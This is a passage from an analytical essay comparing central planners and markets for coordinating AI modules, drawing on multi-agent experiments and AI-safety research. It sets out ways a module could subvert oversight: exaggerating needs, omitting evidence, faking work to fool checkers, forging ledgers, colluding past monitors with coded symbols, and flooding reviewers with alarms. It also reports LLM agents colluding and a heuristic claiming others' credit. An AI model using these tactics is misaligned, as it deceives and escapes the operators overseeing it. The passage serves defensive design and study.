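A small experiment by Rohit Krishnan, a co-author of *MarketBench*, did include a central orchestrator. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* describes the experiment, in which he wrote 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis, and tried three arrangements. In the first, one strong model worked alone. In the second, a strong model acted as a hub, splitting each task among three workers, criticising their answers and revising the result. In the third, three models bid for each task, a judge marked the answer, and the market updated the winner's reputation.

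| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Hub | 6.7 | $5.33 |

The hub cost four times as much as the market and did worse. However, the market had an advantage unrelated to prices, because another model could try if the judge rejected an answer. A hub with the same judge could do this too. Suppose each of two models has a 50% chance of solving a problem, their failures are independent, and the judge is always right. A second attempt then raises the chance of success to 75%, regardless of how the first model was chosen.

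The scores by type of task fit this explanation. On reasoning, the market averaged 7.1, the single model 5.1 and the hub 5.2. One probability problem accounted for much of the difference, and only the market runs found its answer. Judging from the averages, the single model scored roughly 8.3 on the other ten tasks, the hub 7.5 and the market 7.3. Bidding also left the job unfilled in four of the market's 15 coding runs.

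Krishnan credits the market's success to retries and the diversity of the models, and says the bidding was bad. The live trial in *MarketBench* supports him, since a central assigner did about as well as the market under the same conditions. The experiment had only 15 tasks, so it is better evidence that an elaborate hub can waste money than that a market should replace it.

### How errors spread

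A larger study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested central control and communication between agents, but not markets. It covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools and token budget for each structure. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator assigned work and checked it. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debated until they agreed. In an *independent* team, the agents did not communicate, and a final step only joined their answers together.

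| Task | One agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Across all tasks, the centralised and decentralised teams were within about 1.5 points of each other and of the single agent, but the differences between tasks were much larger. Financial questions split into company filings, news and operations, which agents can study at the same time. The planning tasks needed a few steps in strict order, so the orchestrator created unnecessary subtasks, such as sending an agent to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

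Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised ones and 4.4 in centralised ones. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple reason why a central checker might help. If each of n agents makes an error with probability p, a single uncaught error ruins the result, and the checker catches a fraction d of errors, the chance of failure is

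1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

If four agents each have a 10% error rate, the team fails 34% of the time without a checker. With a checker that catches three quarters of the errors, it fails just under 10% of the time, about as often as a single agent working on one part.

The factor of 17.2 measures the extra work that errors between agents cause, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the tokens in each run. It can't be a ratio of failure rates, because in the formula above n agents can fail at most n times as often as one, and the teams in the main comparison had at most four agents. The teams' error rates, measured by tasks failed, were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The factor also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams.

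The safest conclusion is that someone should check the work before the system combines it. Agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Checking doesn't require central allocation, since a market can pay for it, as the Omni-MATH auction did.

The study also complicates the earlier finding that compute may be better spent on the orchestrator than on its workers. On the web-research task, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator beat teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator in all three model families. Where to put the strongest model probably depends on whether the task is harder to divide or to carry out.

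### Which tasks suit which scheme

A task that depends on one continuous line of thought is usually best left to one agent. The Minecraft planning tasks were like this, and so were most of Krishnan's coding tasks, where one model had to keep track of a whole design and its edge cases. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve about 45% of a set of tasks. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones will pass that mark more often.

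An orchestrator does best when a task's parts are separate and easy to identify in advance, as with the financial questions. In Krishnan's test, the hub won only one coding task, a clean-up job that divided neatly into validation, discount rules and assembling the result. An orchestrator is also safer when only one module can do a particular step.

Markets look most promising when several capable agents can do each step and the best order depends on the results of earlier steps, as in the News Market. Dispersed information alone may not give markets an advantage. The HotpotQA agents each held a different paragraph, but the market did no better than a controller that could open any of them. If answers are easy to check and the available models fail on different problems, a second attempt is the first thing to add, with or without bidding.

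All these experiments measured performance and cost, not safety. Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work. Trivedi and colleagues came closest to a stress test. In one version of their simulation, each bidder chose the bid that most reduced the total value while giving up no more than 5% of its best possible profit. The total fell only from 99.2% to 98.8% of the maximum. But the profit limit restricted which bids they could choose, and they could do damage only by winning a prompt that another model would have handled better or more cheaply.

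## How a module could subvert each scheme

A module with its own objective might sacrifice far more profit than the saboteurs in Trivedi and colleagues' simulation could, and it could attack more than the bidding. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the general problem *subsystem alignment*, where an agent made of parts can have adversaries inside it as well as outside. They trace this problem to subgoals, pointers and search.

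### How parts come to work against the whole

An agent that builds houses may need a part that works on stairs. If that part's only objective is stairs, it may use up the whole budget on them. Its subgoal should therefore refer to the main goal, so that it builds stairs that suit a house. But a part that had the entire main goal would be a second house-building agent, and dividing the work would have achieved nothing. In practice the designer gives the part a simpler objective, such as raising the wider system's estimate of how the stairs are going. The part can then do well by raising the estimate without improving the stairs.

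Search is harder to guard against because nobody chooses the objective of the program it finds. Training searches a huge number of possible programs and keeps those that score well. A search for a program that makes good pizza might find one whose objective is to knead dough, which scores well as long as kneading leads to pizza.

Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, is an early example. It revised its own *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, and used them to design fleets for a war game. According to George Johnson's article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, each concept had a "Worth" of up to 1,000, which changed with experience. The Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 after Eurisko discovered that armour stopped them. Each concept also had a slot for its creator. At first every slot held Lenat's name, but over time more and more held the names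 of heuristics.

One new heuristic rose almost to the top of the scale only by finding valuable discoveries by other heuristics and adding its own name to the list of creators. Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to stop because the heuristics could rewrite the program's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small part of the code to where they couldn't change it.

Lenat could see what his heuristic was doing once he looked, but a more capable module might behave well during testing and pursue its own objective later, when that does the most damage. Demski and Garrabrant use a toy problem to show how little testing can rule out. Suppose an operator needs a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a disaster. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. As programs get longer, the longest possible delay grows faster than any computable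 function, so in the worst case no feasible test is long enough. Real modules are unlikely to be the worst case, but a planner's scores and a market's balances both have this weakness because they are records of past behaviour.

Demski and Garrabrant also want designs to have *robustness to relative scale*, which means not depending on the parts being about equally capable. Their example is two neural networks trained against each other, one producing fake images and the other trying to spot them. If one gets too strong, the other stops getting a useful training signal. An auction has the same weakness, since it may work well among equals but fail when one bidder can predict every other bid or do a step that nobody else can. A planner that relies on outwitting its modules also has this weakness.

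Their main advice is to build a unified system that doesn't work at cross purposes to itself, which is awkward for any scheme that relies on competition. A defender of markets could reply that modules can compete without working at cross purposes. VCG payments, for example, align a module's private incentive with the main goal. That reply holds only while credits matter to the module and the reward measures what the operator wants. Aligning each part separately isn't enough either. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* that well-meaning agents can still interpret the same message differently, as when several self-driving cars receive the message "slow down due to road conditions".

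### Attacks on a planner

A module benefits from exaggerating its needs only if it loses nothing by making a false report. The planner can use VCG payments or random tests to remove this incentive. Module 3 gained 13.1 units by reporting 50 instead of 20, so if the planner tests one report in 20, the penalty for lying must be worth more than 262 units to the module. The module must also be unable to tell a test from an ordinary run.

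A planner that ignores what modules claim about themselves still has to find out what they have done, and it often relies on their own messages. A module may mislead the planner more effectively by leaving something out than by lying. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between language-model agents and recorded whether anything in the system detected the problem. When part of a message's content was lost, 76% of the resulting failures raised no immediate alarm, compared with 26% when the content was changed and none when the final handover of evidence never arrived. These faults imitated accidents, but a module could omit the same things on purpose. Checking messages against a fixed list of required contents would catch many omissions, but recovering the missing evidence requires a second way to get it that the module doesn't control.

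Repeating a false claim also works. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how far a false claim, such as that a colleague was away all week, spread when several agents repeated it. Belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, although the group's schedule suffered less than its beliefs did. Checking claims against shared records significantly reduced the effect.

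The worst case is a module that gains control of the planner. If module 3 could set the shares, it might take 90 of the 100 hours and leave 6.25 and 3.75 to the others. The system would lose 136 units of value, compared with 7.9 from the false report of 50. Every module depends on the planner, so corrupting it affects them all.

Nakamura and colleagues found a milder version of this in a simulated hospital network, where one agent controlled the shared resources. They measured each result as a shortfall from the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. When colluding agents included the resource controller and pursued their own gain, their shortfall was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 for groups that tried to collude unnoticed without the controller. The colluders who had the controller also left the network's total about the same as when nobody colluded, so an overseer who watched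 only the total would have seen nothing wrong. When colluders aimed to do damage, the network's shortfall rose to 0.16 to 0.30.

One defence is to make the planner as simple as possible. Dividing the hours in the running example takes a line of arithmetic, which a fixed program can do and anyone can check. Whatever estimates the values of *a* is the part worth corrupting. The operator could use three separate estimators and take the middle figure, so that one corrupt estimator cannot push the result outside the range of the two honest estimates. If each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and these chances are independent, at least two will be corrupt 2.8% of the time. If the three are copies of one model, they will probably all be corrupt whenever one is, which leaves the risk near 10%.

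### Hierarchies and flat groups with faulty members

Central decision-making seems to limit the damage from a faulty worker. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in each of six systems produce subtle errors. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat groups, where all the agents talk to one another, and 23.7% in chains. The drop was largest in code generation, at 22.6%, and smallest in translation, at 4.7%. The faulty agent was a debater rather than the judge, or a solver rather than the critic, and never gave the final answer. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the central planner is faulty.

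Zhou and colleagues got nearly the opposite ranking. With faulty messages, a flat team completed 53.0% of its tasks, while a hierarchy completed 3.2% and a chain 3.3%. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, since a run with the right answer could count as a failure if its supporting evidence was missing.

Redundancy explains both results better than hierarchy does. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, the agent at the top usually saw several answers to the same question, so it could reject a bad one. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the hierarchy had a supervisor with a single worker, while the flat team had an extra path that carried the worker's evidence straight to the decision-maker. The flat team's advantage came almost entirely from faults at the last handover, which this path bypassed. For faults earlier in the work, the two structures were within 0.7 percentage points of each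 other. A planner meant to withstand bad modules should therefore have two sources for anything important. Neither experiment provides evidence about what would happen if the planner itself were the bad module.

### Attacks on a market

#### Wealth and monopoly

A module can turn past success into control if its savings keep growing and it can spend them on anything. Suppose two modules start with equal credits, and one's balance grows by 2% a round while the other's stays the same. After 100 rounds, the first module has 88% of the credits. It can then outbid the other for almost any step, including steps unrelated to the work that earned its credits.

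A tax on savings limits how much sabotage a module can pay for. If a module earns 1 credit a round and loses a tenth of its savings to tax each time, it can never hold more than 10. The saboteur in the competitive chain, which lost 3 credits each time it bought a step to do it badly, could do this three times in a row before having to save up again. But the tax also makes it harder for an honest module to save for an idea that a planner would have rejected, and letting modules do that was one of the better arguments for a market.

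Fast-growing wealth is also a warning sign. Modules in a competitive chain earn little more than their costs, so a module whose wealth keeps growing probably has no effective rival. A monopoly depends on a step that only one module can do, so the remedy is to add a second module that can do it, even if slightly less well.

A module with a wide range of abilities might also become a monopoly, but the generalist in *Economy of Minds*, which had every tool, soon fell back to a single copy. The paper attributes this to the specialists developing precise rules for narrow jobs while the generalist's prompt filled up with broad instructions.

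This is mildly reassuring about breadth, but the generalist wasn't trying to take over. It ran on the same language model as the specialists, it couldn't change its own bid, and the test covered about 30 tasks. Robustness to relative scale would matter if the generalist had a better model or an objective of its own.

#### False identities and forged money

If every account gets a budget, a module can increase its budget by opening more accounts. Spawn prevented this by making subtasks share their parent's income. False identities can also defeat VCG, even without extra money. Suppose module A needs two machines together and values the pair at 10, while module B values the pair at 6. With honest bids, A wins and pays 6. But if B opens two accounts and each bids 10 for one machine, their combined bid of 20 beats A's 10.

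Neither account pays anything, because under the VCG calculation neither reduces the value the others receive. Without B's first account, the others could receive at most 10, either with the pair going to A or with one machine going to B's second account. The second account already receives 10 when the first is present, so the others appear to lose nothing. The same calculation applies to the second account. B gets both machines free, and the system loses 4 units of value. Truthful bidding is the best strategy under VCG only if each module has one identity, so the operator has to issue the accounts and treat all of a module's sub-agents as a single bidder.

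A module can forge money if it can alter the ledger or exploit a bug in the accounting. Modules in Baum and Durdanovic's Hayek machine quickly exploited such bugs, despite its property rights. The operator can apply Lenat's remedy by keeping the ledger where no module can write to it. The operator can also check after every round that the balances add up to the previous total, plus rewards, minus taxes. This detects newly created credits but not stolen ones, because theft leaves the total unchanged. The paying module must therefore also authorise each payment.

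#### Fooling whoever pays

The hardest attack to block with market rules is earning the reward without doing the work. In the competitive chain, where the reward is 10, an honest module bids up to 9 for the last step. Suppose another module can fake that step for 0.1, and the checker accepts 95% of its fakes. The faking module expects to earn 9.5, so it can bid up to 9.4 and win. Once other modules copy the trick, prices rise back along the chain, and the operator gets 7.4 instead of 7 for the first step. No module loses money, and the accounts improve even though the work has become worse.

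To make faking unprofitable here, the checker has to catch 9% of the fakes. If honest work on the last step cost 5 instead of 1, the checker would have to catch 49%, so difficult work needs much stricter checking. A deposit of 10 credits, which the module loses whenever the checker rejects its work, would lower that 49% to 25%. But an honest module may then decline a task if its success is doubtful.

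*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily sellers could fool language models buying on a customer's behalf. Sellers tried tricks including fake awards, invented reviews and *prompt injection* (instructions to the buyer hidden in ordinary text). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but sellers using prompt injection often received every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller open models. The safety of a payment system can therefore depend heavily on which model approves the payments.

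All the buyers also had a simpler weakness. They accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time. A module selling to such a buyer would gain more by answering quickly than by answering well. An operator can remove that advantage by holding all proposals until a deadline and showing them in random order.

### Collusion

Second-price auctions, which reward honest bids, can be the easiest to rig. Suppose five modules each value an hour at 10 and agree to take turns winning it unopposed. In a second-price auction, the chosen winner can bid 10, so a cheat who outbid it would have to pay 10 and gain nothing. The modules therefore don't need to trust each other. In a first-price auction, the chosen winner pays its own bid, so it bids almost nothing, and a cheat can take the hour for slightly more. The cheat gains nearly 10 at once but gives up an average of 2 per round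 if the agreement then collapses, so cheating is worthwhile only if the agreement would otherwise have lasted less than about five more rounds.

Modules can therefore collude in a first-price auction only if they expect to keep bidding against each other and can tell who cheated. Sealed bids and frequent changes of bidders make these conditions harder to meet. In either type of auction, an outside bidder reduces the gain from colluding. If the operator's own model always bids 9, the five modules can save at most 1 per hour between them.

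Bankruptcy doesn't reliably remove colluders. *Economy of Minds* proves that an agent that keeps bidding more than it earns will eventually go broke. But payments between members of a colluding group cancel out, so only the group's income from outsiders matters. A group that breaks even can survive indefinitely and may become a monopoly. The proof also assumes that malicious agents overbid, so it doesn't cover a module that does profitable work and spends the proceeds on its own objective.

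#### What language models do

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues studied a market where buyers and sellers both post prices. Each lot cost the sellers $80 and was worth $100 to the buyers, so the competitive price was $90.

| Condition for sellers | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 |
| Messages allowed | $90.52 |
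| Messages, with a monitor | $86.24 |
| Messages, with pressure from a chief executive | $96.26 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 |

By itself, the monitor lowered prices, but it made almost no difference once the sellers were under pressure to keep profits up. When it caught them colluding, it cut their messages to five characters, and some then sent single symbols such as "↓", which could still signal a price change. Colluding did not make the sellers richer, because their high asking prices lost them trades. Their total profit averaged $451 with messages and $613 without, though the margins of error were wide. In a compute market, the equivalent would be processor time going unused while modules held out for a better price.

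Nakamura and colleagues tested whether agents would collude without being told to. They gave two agents in a cooperative team a private channel and no instruction to misuse it. With 11 of 19 models, the pair did better relative to the rest of the team than it did without the channel. This is weak evidence of collusion, because if the channel made no difference, each model would have about an even chance of a positive change, and 11 or more would show one nearly a third of the time. The gains could also have come from the extra communication rather than the secrecy. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the number rose to 15 of 19, which chance would produce only about 1% of the time.

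The agents' conversations were a poor guide to their actions. Without the instruction, a language-model judge found only two models' messages clearly more collusive. In other cases, agents planned to collude and then didn't. An overseer would need to watch both what modules write and what they take. The pricing game, in which Anthropic's agents matched public prices without exchanging messages, also suggests this.

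#### Diverse systems or copies

Eric Drexler, Miller's co-author on the agoric designs, has argued that people can prevent collusion even among extremely capable AI systems. Collusion succeeds only if everyone who could expose it stays quiet. That becomes harder as the systems become more numerous and varied, and as designers restrict their communication and memory. Designers can also reward a system for finding faults in another's work. If ten modules each have an independent 10% chance of exposing a plot, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

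The objection is that the modules of a real AI system are often copies of one model. Because they have the same training, they are likely to share any hidden aim and tend to overlook the same errors. They may be able to coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do by working out what it would do itself. With ten such copies, the chance of exposure stays close to 10%. Drexler's argument is about diverse systems, so the objection limits where it applies but doesn't refute it.

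There is little evidence on whether diversity helps. In Agrawal and colleagues' market, sellers running on GPT-4.1 alone averaged a price of $91.44, those on Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone averaged $88.63, and a mixed group averaged $89.37. The mixed price lies between the other two, as it would if each model behaved as it did when alone, so mixing didn't visibly disrupt anything. But those sellers could talk freely and met for 30 rounds, and Drexler's case depends on restricting both communication and repeated interaction.

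Diversity also conflicts with Demski and Garrabrant's advice to keep the system unified. Suppose any given model has a 10% chance of having a hidden harmful aim. If the system uses one model throughout, there is a 10% chance that every module is bad and a 90% chance that none are. With five independent models, the chance that at least one is bad rises to 41%, but the chance that a majority are bad is below 1%. A mixed system is therefore safer only if it can withstand one or two bad modules. A design with a single powerful planner can't do that if the planner is one of the bad modules.

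### The same attacks under both schemes

Most of these attacks have a counterpart under the other scheme.

| Attack | Against a planner | In a market | Cost of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating needs | Free unless the planner tests | Costs credits | Compute for tests |
| Building on past success | A good record brings more hours | Savings buy control | Fewer bets on unproven ideas |
| Being the only supplier | The planner has to accept poor work | The module names its price | A second supplier |
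| Multiplying identities | More voices for a false claim | More budgets, or free wins | Slower entry for new modules |
| Altering records | False scores or credit for others' work | Forged or stolen credits | Low, if modules can't write to the records |
| Fooling the checker | More hours for fake work | More profit from fake work | Stricter checks and deposits |
| Colluding | Matching false reports | Rigged bids | Outside bidders, different models |
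| Corrupting the centre | Controls every share directly | Controls the auction and ledger | Simple code, separate estimators |

A market gives an ordinary module more ways to cheat than a planner does, because the module can also accumulate, forge and pool money. But a module can gain more by subverting a planner, because control over allocation is concentrated there. The centre of a market can be a short fixed program that runs auctions and keeps accounts, whereas a planner that has to judge the value of each module's work is often a language model, which a persuasive message can mislead.

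The market's defences also interfere with one another. Second-price auctions encourage honest bids from modules acting alone but make bid-rigging self-enforcing. Deposits discourage fake work, but modules must save up for them, and a tax on savings slows this down. Sealed bids let a colluder break the agreement without the others noticing, but they also hide the collusion from the overseer unless the overseer can open them.

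## What an overseer can see, and the limits it can set

An overseer can open sealed bids and compare them for signs of collusion, but each bid is only a number and doesn't show what the module would use the compute for. A planner can leave a fuller record by giving a reason for every share, although the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

### Plans and reasons, bids and balances

A planner's main record is the plan itself. If the planner is a fixed program, anyone can rerun it on the same reports and get the same shares, so the calculation explains the result. A language-model orchestrator gives its reasons in prose. It might write that module 3 got extra hours because its task was urgent, when the orchestrator was swayed by the confident tone of module 3's message. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) says of such agents that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing",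 which applies to planners as much as to modules.

The overseer can test a stated reason by running a copy of the planner on the same inputs with that reason removed. If module 3 still gets the extra hours when its task is no longer urgent, urgency wasn't the cause. These tests use compute and cover only the reasons somebody thinks to check, but they are practical with a planner because a single component makes the whole decision.

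A market leaves a record of bids, payments and balances. In the chained auctions that Gemp and colleagues built, a log of sales would list every module that owned a task, what it paid and what it received from the next owner. An overseer could trace a bad result back through the chain and see which modules had profited from it.

The log wouldn't show why an agent bid a given amount. In the first-price version, an agent's bid is its estimate of what the step is worth, multiplied by a learned fraction below 1. A bid of 6 could come from an estimate of 10 and a fraction of 0.6, or from 7.5 and 0.8. The estimate is the expected resale price minus the cost of compute, so a lower bid could reflect weaker demand or more expensive compute. An operator who owns the bidding networks can log each of these quantities, but would still have only the outputs of a small neural network.

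Even a complete record may not show whether the work was good. In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which 25 language-model agents hired one another, and the researchers could see every step from posting a job to paying for it. The hiring agent inspected the finished work, then chose to pay between 50% and 100% of the agreed price. About 42% of transactions ended in disputes, with no sign of a decline over 24 rounds. An overseer can use a log to identify the parties to a dispute and the amount at stake, but someone still has to examine the work to decide who is right.

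### What a price leaves out

Suppose a hardware failure removes 50 of the 100 hours in the running example. The price of compute rises from 1.0 to 2.0, and modules 2 and 3 cut their use to 15 and 10 hours. Suppose instead that the hardware is fine but module 1's *a* rises from 50 to 150. The price again rises to 2.0, and modules 2 and 3 make the same cuts. Like Hayek's users of tin, they respond correctly without any information about the cause.

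The overseer needs to know whether hardware failed or demand surged. After a failure it should repair the hardware, and after a surge it should find out whether module 1 has made a discovery or is hoarding compute. The overseer can tell the failure from the surge by looking at the allocation, because module 1 gets 25 hours after the failure and 75 after the surge. But it can't tell a discovery from hoarding by looking at the price or the allocation.

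Coordinating modules through prices can make them harder to oversee. A price reduces communication by leaving out most of the information the modules hold, some of which may be evidence of a problem. If every bidder had to explain its bid to the whole market, most of that reduction would be lost, and the overseer would have to read a thousand possibly false explanations instead of one.

A partial solution is for each module to record its inputs, messages and estimates in a log that nobody reads unless something goes wrong, while the market runs on prices alone. The modules must not be able to alter past entries. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests a ledger that programs can add to but not edit. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry creates a detectable mismatch. The ledger protects entries once they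 are written, but a module can still write a false one.

Permanent records also have a drawback. Hadfield and Koh point out that buyers may choose mostly the few agents with long, favourable records, and that erasing old records might prevent this. The overseer could keep the full history for investigations and show buyers only the recent part.

Prices can also mislead the overseer even when every trade is honest. Hadfield and Koh explain that prices stay accurate despite agents' mistakes only if each agent is small, the mistakes are independent, and they average out to zero. Copies of one model are unlikely to meet these conditions. If all three modules in the running example overestimate their *a* by 20%, each still gets the right number of hours, but the price is 1.2 instead of 1.0. An operator who can rent extra hours for 1.1 would then rent too many, and adding more copies to the market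 wouldn't correct the error.

### Watching at machine speed

People can't read every transaction record in a fast market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tiers of oversight. Automated monitors watch all transactions and flag suspicious ones. A second automated system can temporarily freeze an account or transaction while it gathers evidence. Human experts review only the most complex, unfamiliar or serious cases.

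Suppose a market makes a million trades a day and the monitors flag one in a thousand. If a person needs ten minutes per case, reviewing all 1,000 would take 167 hours of work a day. If the second tier resolves 95% of them, the remaining 50 would take just over eight hours, which one person could manage.

The weakness is that the lower tiers decide what people see. A monitor that runs on the same model as the modules may overlook the same problems they do, and a module could deliberately trigger so many alarms that reviewers stop looking closely. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its human reviewers. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged trades would give people some evidence that doesn't depend on the monitors' judgement.

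### What each control does to the rest of the system

*Changing the planner's objective* affects every module at once. If the overseer halves the weight on module 1's work in the running example, the shares change from 50, 30 and 20 hours to 33.3, 40 and 26.7. Modules 2 and 3 get more compute even though the overseer had no opinion about them. A planner that is a fixed program applies the change in its next plan, but a trained planner may need days of retraining and testing.

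*A veto* blocks a single decision and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. It works well when decisions are large and rare. A planner that makes a decision every ten seconds makes 360 an hour, while a person who needs two minutes for each can check 30. The overseer could review only requests above a certain size, but it would have to add up each module's requests, since a module could split a large request into many small ones. A market has no overall plan, so the overseer could veto only individual sales.

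*Cutting a budget* can take a long time to work. For example, the saboteur in the competitive chain could make ten more purchases from its savings after its income stopped. A cut also gives the other modules more compute. If three modules spend budgets of 50, 30 and 20 in full and the overseer halves module 3's, the price falls from 1 to 0.9, and modules 1 and 2 get 55.6 and 33.3 hours instead of 50 and 30.

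*Taxes* apply from the next transaction. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives the example of agents that fill a shared database with near-duplicates, which makes searches slower and less accurate. An agent would pay a high fee to add text that is 95% redundant and a low fee to add something new. The paper also suggests a tiny tax on every interaction between agents. At a thousandth of a credit per interaction, the agents that made 2.4 million job requests would have paid 2,400 credits. The rate matters because the same tax falls on useful trades, and Baum and Durdanovic's economy collapsed when its tax on compute was too high.

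A market can also penalise safety by accident. A module that uses 10% of its compute to check its work has to charge more than one that doesn't check, and buyers who can't tell the difference will choose the cheaper one. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that let careful agents charge a higher price. An operator could also pay for the checks directly.

*A hard cap* works as soon as the operating system enforces it, whatever the module's objective. Suppose the overseer caps module 1 at 30 hours. The other modules then get 42 and 28 hours, and the system loses 8.7 units of value. Another hour would be worth 1.67 units to module 1 but only 0.71 to either of the others. If the value curves are accurate, raising the cap by one hour would therefore recover about 0.95 units.

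Freezing an account stops a module from buying anything, but it may leave the module holding a half-finished task, and any helpers it has already paid will keep working. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore calls for systems that track every process an agent has started or delegated, so that an overseer can stop them all and safely resume them after a false alarm. The paper also proposes circuit breakers that respond in stages. A sudden rise in trading might first trigger higher fees or a limit on requests in one part of the market, and only later a pause of all non-essential activity.

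*Removing a module* permanently can do more damage in a market than in a planned system. A planner can give the work to another module, if one exists. In a market, the removal may leave a step with only one bidder, which can cause the kind of collapse that Gemp and colleagues saw. An overseer should therefore have a replacement ready before it removes a module. The same caution applies to filtering out weak performers before bidding begins, which Trivedi and colleagues consider.

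In the market that Liu and colleagues built, removing more agents more often could make performance worse. Two gentler measures also backfired. Revealing which model each agent ran on led agents to trade mainly within their own model family, and telling agents to be honest produced more disputes than telling them to be adversarial. Each test was run only once, so the details may not hold up, but the results are a good reason to try a control on a small part of a system first.

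### Charging or capping a risky module

Suppose a module does useful work, but each extra hour it runs also harms the rest of the system. The overseer can charge for each hour and let the module decide how many to buy, or it can cap the hours. The economist Martin Weitzman compared these two controls for large organisations and whole economies in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). They give the same result when the overseer has perfect information, but differ when it has to set the charge or cap before it knows how much the extra hours are worth.

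Let *b* be the rate at which the value of another hour falls as the module uses more, and *h* the rate at which the harm from another hour rises. Let s² be the variance of the overseer's error about the value of another hour. If both rates are constant, the expected advantage of a charge over a cap is

(s²/2b²) × (b − h).

A charge is better if *b* is larger than *h*, and a cap is better if *h* is larger. The formula applies Weitzman's result to compute and is not a finding about AI systems.

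Suppose the overseer expects the value of another hour to be 40 − x when the module has used x hours, but the true value is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower. Then s² is 4 and *b* is 1. If the harm from another hour is 3x, *h* is 3, and the expected value and the harm are both 30 at ten hours. The overseer can therefore cap the module at ten hours or charge it 30 per hour. The table compares the charge with the cap. Its last column shows a second case, in which the harm is 25 + 0.5x and *h* is 0.5.

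| | Hours under the charge | Change in value | Change in harm, h = 3 | Change in harm, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worth more than expected | 12 | +62 | +66 | +61 |
| Hours worth less than expected | 8 | −58 | −54 | −59 |
| Advantage of the charge | | | −4 | +1 |

Under the charge, the module responds to good news by using 12 hours. When harm rises steeply, the best response is 10.5 hours, so the module overreacts. When harm rises gently, the best response is 11.3 hours, which is closer to 12 than to the cap of 10.

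A cap therefore suits harms with a sharp threshold, such as using so much memory that a shared machine crashes. A charge suits harms that build up gradually, such as database queries that each slow the other modules slightly. Weitzman illustrates the case for fixed quantities with an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for planes might bring disastrously few. Bidding could likewise leave monitors and shutdown routines with too little compute, which is another reason to exempt them from it.

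Weitzman also warned that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can. If *b* were 0.1 instead of 1, an error of 2 in the overseer's estimate would change the module's use by 20 hours instead of 2. An agent that can divide its work among many copies may have a value curve this flat.

#### When the module has its own objective

The formula counts everything the module gains as a benefit to the system, which is wrong if the module sometimes uses extra compute for an objective of its own. Suppose the unexpected 2 units of value in the example serve only the module's own objective. Even in the case with gently rising harm, the charge is then 3 units worse than the cap. With this kind of error, a cap is better however gently the harm rises, because a charge lets the module adjust its compute use in response to information unrelated to useful work.

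Weitzman's result also assumes that errors about value are unrelated to errors about harm. He notes that the comparison changes if they are linked, as they could be for a risky module. A module that has just found a security flaw might have much more use for compute just when it is most dangerous. In the gentle case, if harm per hour is 1 higher whenever value is 2 higher, and 1 lower whenever value is 2 lower, the charge's advantage of 1 becomes a disadvantage of 1.

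#### Many modules and frequent adjustments

Charges work better when they apply to many independent modules, because higher use by some offsets lower use by others. If ten modules share the work and the harm depends only on their total hours, *h* in Weitzman's extended formula becomes *h* × (r + (1 − r)/10), where r is the correlation between the modules' needs. When *h* is 3 and the needs are uncorrelated, the charge is 1.4 units better than a cap, rather than 4 units worse. With a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for copies of one model with similar tasks, the charge is still 3.5 units worse.

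The choice between a charge and a cap matters less if the overseer can adjust its controls quickly. Weitzman observed that it wouldn't matter at all if planners could adjust continually and producers responded at once. Software can come closer to this condition than an economy can, because a program can reset a cap every second. But the program also needs up-to-date information about value and harm. If a person has to judge the harm once a day, the module will run all day under yesterday's charge or cap.

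### Limits that always give way

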